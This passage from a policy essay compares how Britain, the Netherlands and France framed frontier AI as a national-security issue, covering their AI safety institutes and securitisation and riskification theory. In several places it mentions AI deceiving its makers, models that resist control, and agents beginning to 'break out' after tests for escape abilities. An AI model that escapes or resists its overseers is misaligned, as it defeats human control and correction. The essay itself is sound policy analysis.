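The two governments also saw the technology differently. The Dutch services relied on a 2021 report by the government's scientific council, which described AI as a "system technology" like electricity or the steam engine. On that view, AI spreads through the whole economy over decades, and the natural questions are who controls the supply, what happens when it fails, and whom it treats unfairly. Sunak's government focused on a few models from a few companies and asked what the next models might be able to do.

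The Dutch services included discrimination in their national-security analysis. Their list of national interests covers social and political stability, and their method counts damage to the democratic rule of law and to human-rights treaties, whereas the British method leaves rights out. The Dutch had a recent reason for concern, because their tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm.

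Dutch politicians moved towards the British position in 2026. In April the digital economy minister, Aerdts (2026), told parliament that she shared experts' concerns about increasingly autonomous AI assistants, including the risk to human control. On 17 September, after the summer's incidents, Prime Minister Rob Jetten said he wanted a Dutch AI safety institute like those in other European countries, according to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026). TNO (2026) studied AI safety scenarios and the rise of such institutes elsewhere.

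A week after Jetten's remarks, the senator Nicolaï (2026) asked in *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï (PvdD)* whether the government still stood by the "very small" judgement of 2024. He also asked whether Dutch security law could deal with a danger from a private company's AI system with no hostile person behind it. Loss of control is awkward to score under the British method because it raises the same question.

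The older emphasis remains. NCSC-NL's *AI is accelerating and amplifying threats*, a joint statement that September by seven Dutch security, police and government bodies, was about cyber attacks. In November the government published a broad AI plan to gain from the technology, limit reliance on foreign powers and strengthen national security, as described in Gore-Langton's *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (2026). In June the Dutch government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026) confirmed that the 2022 risk assessment was still part of its overall framework.

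A security habit very similar to Britain's led the Dutch to treat AI as something that makes other threats worse, which is also how it appears in the British register. Dutch ministers became interested in testing frontier models about three years after Sunak did, once there had been serious incidents to react to.

Finland would be another good test, because its emergency planning is at least as thorough as Britain's and involves businesses and voluntary groups as well as the state. Yet Britain set up what DSIT called the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI.

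### France

France tied its AI institute to national security even more clearly than Britain did. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, announced the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025. Indiplomacy reports that the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, part of the prime minister's office, leads it together with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. Britain's institute belonged to a science and technology department until July 2026.

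Its stated purposes were broader. According to LNE (2025), the national measurement and testing laboratory, INESIA is meant to ensure national security in AI and build the public trust that people need before they will use it widely. In a government dossier, the Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025) presented the institute mainly as a way to create trust. The committee also wanted workers and trade unions to help decide how France regulates AI and brings it into use, and planned "AI cafés" across the country where people could discuss it. (It called INESIA a first in Europe, although the British institute was 15 months older.)

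Ten days after announcing INESIA, France opened the Paris AI summit, the successor to Bletchley. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* criticised the event for turning to "boosterism" and abandoning the caution of earlier summits. So the French government, which had a security secretariat in charge of testing AI, publicly expressed much less worry about advanced AI than the British government had.

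Staffing probably explains part of the difference. INESIA brings together four existing bodies: the national cyber security agency, a computer science institute, a government team that analyses digital platforms, and LNE. LNE alone had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of systems such as language software and robots. These people knew how to measure whether a product works and whether an attacker can break it. Hogarth had instead recruited people who had spent years thinking about AI that deceives its makers. France also had its own AI developer, Mistral, and so had an interest in encouraging people to use Mistral's models.

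More recent French advice still focuses on familiar threats. *IA & cybersécurité* (2026), a note by the Conseil de l’IA et du numérique, discusses Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It remarks that reactions have ranged from panic to denial, and its first point is that attackers and defenders have always competed in this way.

### How much the security tradition explains

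The most likely explanation combines several causes. Extreme-risk researchers raised the worry about controlling AI, and company leaders made it respectable by voicing it themselves. Sunak decided to act on it. Brexit left him free to choose a subject, and London's AI industry made AI a practical choice. Without Sunak or someone like him, Britain might well have waited for an incident, as the Dutch did. If the researchers had not been involved, the taskforce would probably have looked more like INESIA, with a good deal of work on cyber security and little on models that resist control.

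Without the security officials, the taskforce would probably still have existed in 2023, but it would have known less about biological weapons and had weaker links to GCHQ. It might also have had more trouble surviving. When safety became unfashionable in Washington in 2025, ministers could protect the team by calling its work security, and the label was credible because security officials had advised the team from the start. The national-security tradition therefore seems to explain more about how the British focus lasted than about how it began.

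Three countries are too few to be sure of this, and nobody outside government has read the papers GCHQ gave Sunak in the spring of 2023. If those papers contained early warnings about loss of control, the security explanation would look much stronger.

### Securitisation and riskification

International relations scholars have a more exact way to ask whether Britain made AI a security issue. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that issues become security issues partly because of how people talk about them. In the process they called securitisation, a politician or official says that something threatens the survival of something people value, such as the state. If the relevant audience accepts this, the government can take exceptional measures that would normally break the rules. *Emergency measures*, which compares terrorism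 and climate change as security issues, also examines how people describe the threat, whether audiences accept the description, and what emergency measures follow.

Britain's treatment of frontier AI meets the first condition fairly well. Sunak's government suggested that AI might be as dangerous as nuclear war, and Burnham spoke of a "dangerous tipping point". The audience's response has been mixed. Many governments accepted the warning at Bletchley, and many parliamentarians wanted a ban on superintelligent AI, but ministers have never agreed to one.

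Britain has taken few exceptional measures on AI, though ministers had been much tougher on Huawei. Testing is still voluntary, and in late 2026 ministers were only considering a power to restrict access to dangerous models.

In *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), Olaf Corry argued that treating something as a risk follows its own logic, which he called riskification. Other writers had argued that governments now treat risk as the new security and use exceptional measures permanently, even against hypothetical dangers. As Gaan restates Corry's argument, a threat is a direct cause of harm, while a risk is a set of conditions that make harm possible. Governments try to defeat threats, but they manage risks by taking long-term precautions and making whatever they want to protect more resilient.

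If a foreign agency plans to use an AI model to attack a water company, that is a threat, and officials can try to identify and stop the attackers. If thousands of companies give poorly understood AI agents access to their systems, an accident becomes more likely even without an attacker. Officials can respond by testing the models, limiting the agents' permissions and making sure the water company can work without them.

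Riskification describes most of British AI policy better. The government tests models, lists AI as a chronic risk, and advises organisations to contain their agents. Climate change is a close parallel, because it is also listed as a chronic risk and politicians have called it a security issue. Chmutina, Fussey and colleagues trace climate change's changing role in British national policy, and cite Corry's work for the argument that governments should concentrate on mitigation and governance instead of treating it only as a direct threat.

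The national-security habit does not fully explain Britain's framing. Precaution means acting before anyone has proved harm, but in March 2026 British ministers still wanted evidence of serious gaps before legislating. The EU is a better example of precaution, since it requires developers to assess the risk of losing control of their models. Britain has done more on testing and resilience. MI5 and the NCSC also treat hostile uses of AI as threats, with an attacker, an intention and a target.

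The answer also depends on how strictly one defines securitisation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 25 public statements about AI in the United States. They define securitisation as presenting AI as a security issue in a way that justifies exceptional treatment, whether or not that treatment follows. Britain comes closer to meeting this definition than the stricter one, which requires the treatment to follow. It would come close to meeting the stricter one too if Parliament gave ministers the "kill switch" that some peers asked for and ministers used it.

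### Did the security framing narrow the debate?

Critics of Britain's approach have objected that it leaves out some groups as well as some subjects. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that changing "safety" to "security" removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope and gave affected people fewer ways to challenge its work. A trade union can argue with a regulator about biased hiring software, but it has little to contribute to a test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent, and it may not be allowed to see the results.

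Martin's lesson from cyber security also applies here. Ministers who concentrate on an unlikely catastrophe may neglect ordinary cyber attacks, so the frontier framing could narrow security policy too.

The main reply is that it brought money and expertise that would not otherwise have existed. DSIT said in 2023 that Britain was investing more in the safety of advanced AI than any other nation. The government had started that spring with almost no expertise of its own, and within a few years its institute was publishing detailed test results. The knowledge also spread beyond the institute. Peter Wallich, interviewed in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, had worked there as a senior adviser, helping the rest of government prepare for advanced AI. Even the critical paper rates the institute's accountability as adequate, because its published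 evaluations and free testing software make it more open than any voluntary scheme.

This is a good defence of spending the money on frontier AI, since ministers probably would not have found £100 million for research on bias if they had ignored extreme risks. It is a weaker defence of removing bias from the institute's remit. That decision saved very little, because social research had been a small part of the work. Nor did security require it, since the Dutch intelligence services discussed discrimination and loss of control in the same report.

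The Dutch report also shows how breadth can limit depth. It covered war, disinformation, discrimination and the international order, but gave loss of control a single paragraph, which looked dated within two years. The British institute spent those years testing models for the abilities they would need to escape control, so British ministers had their own experts to ask when agents began to break out.
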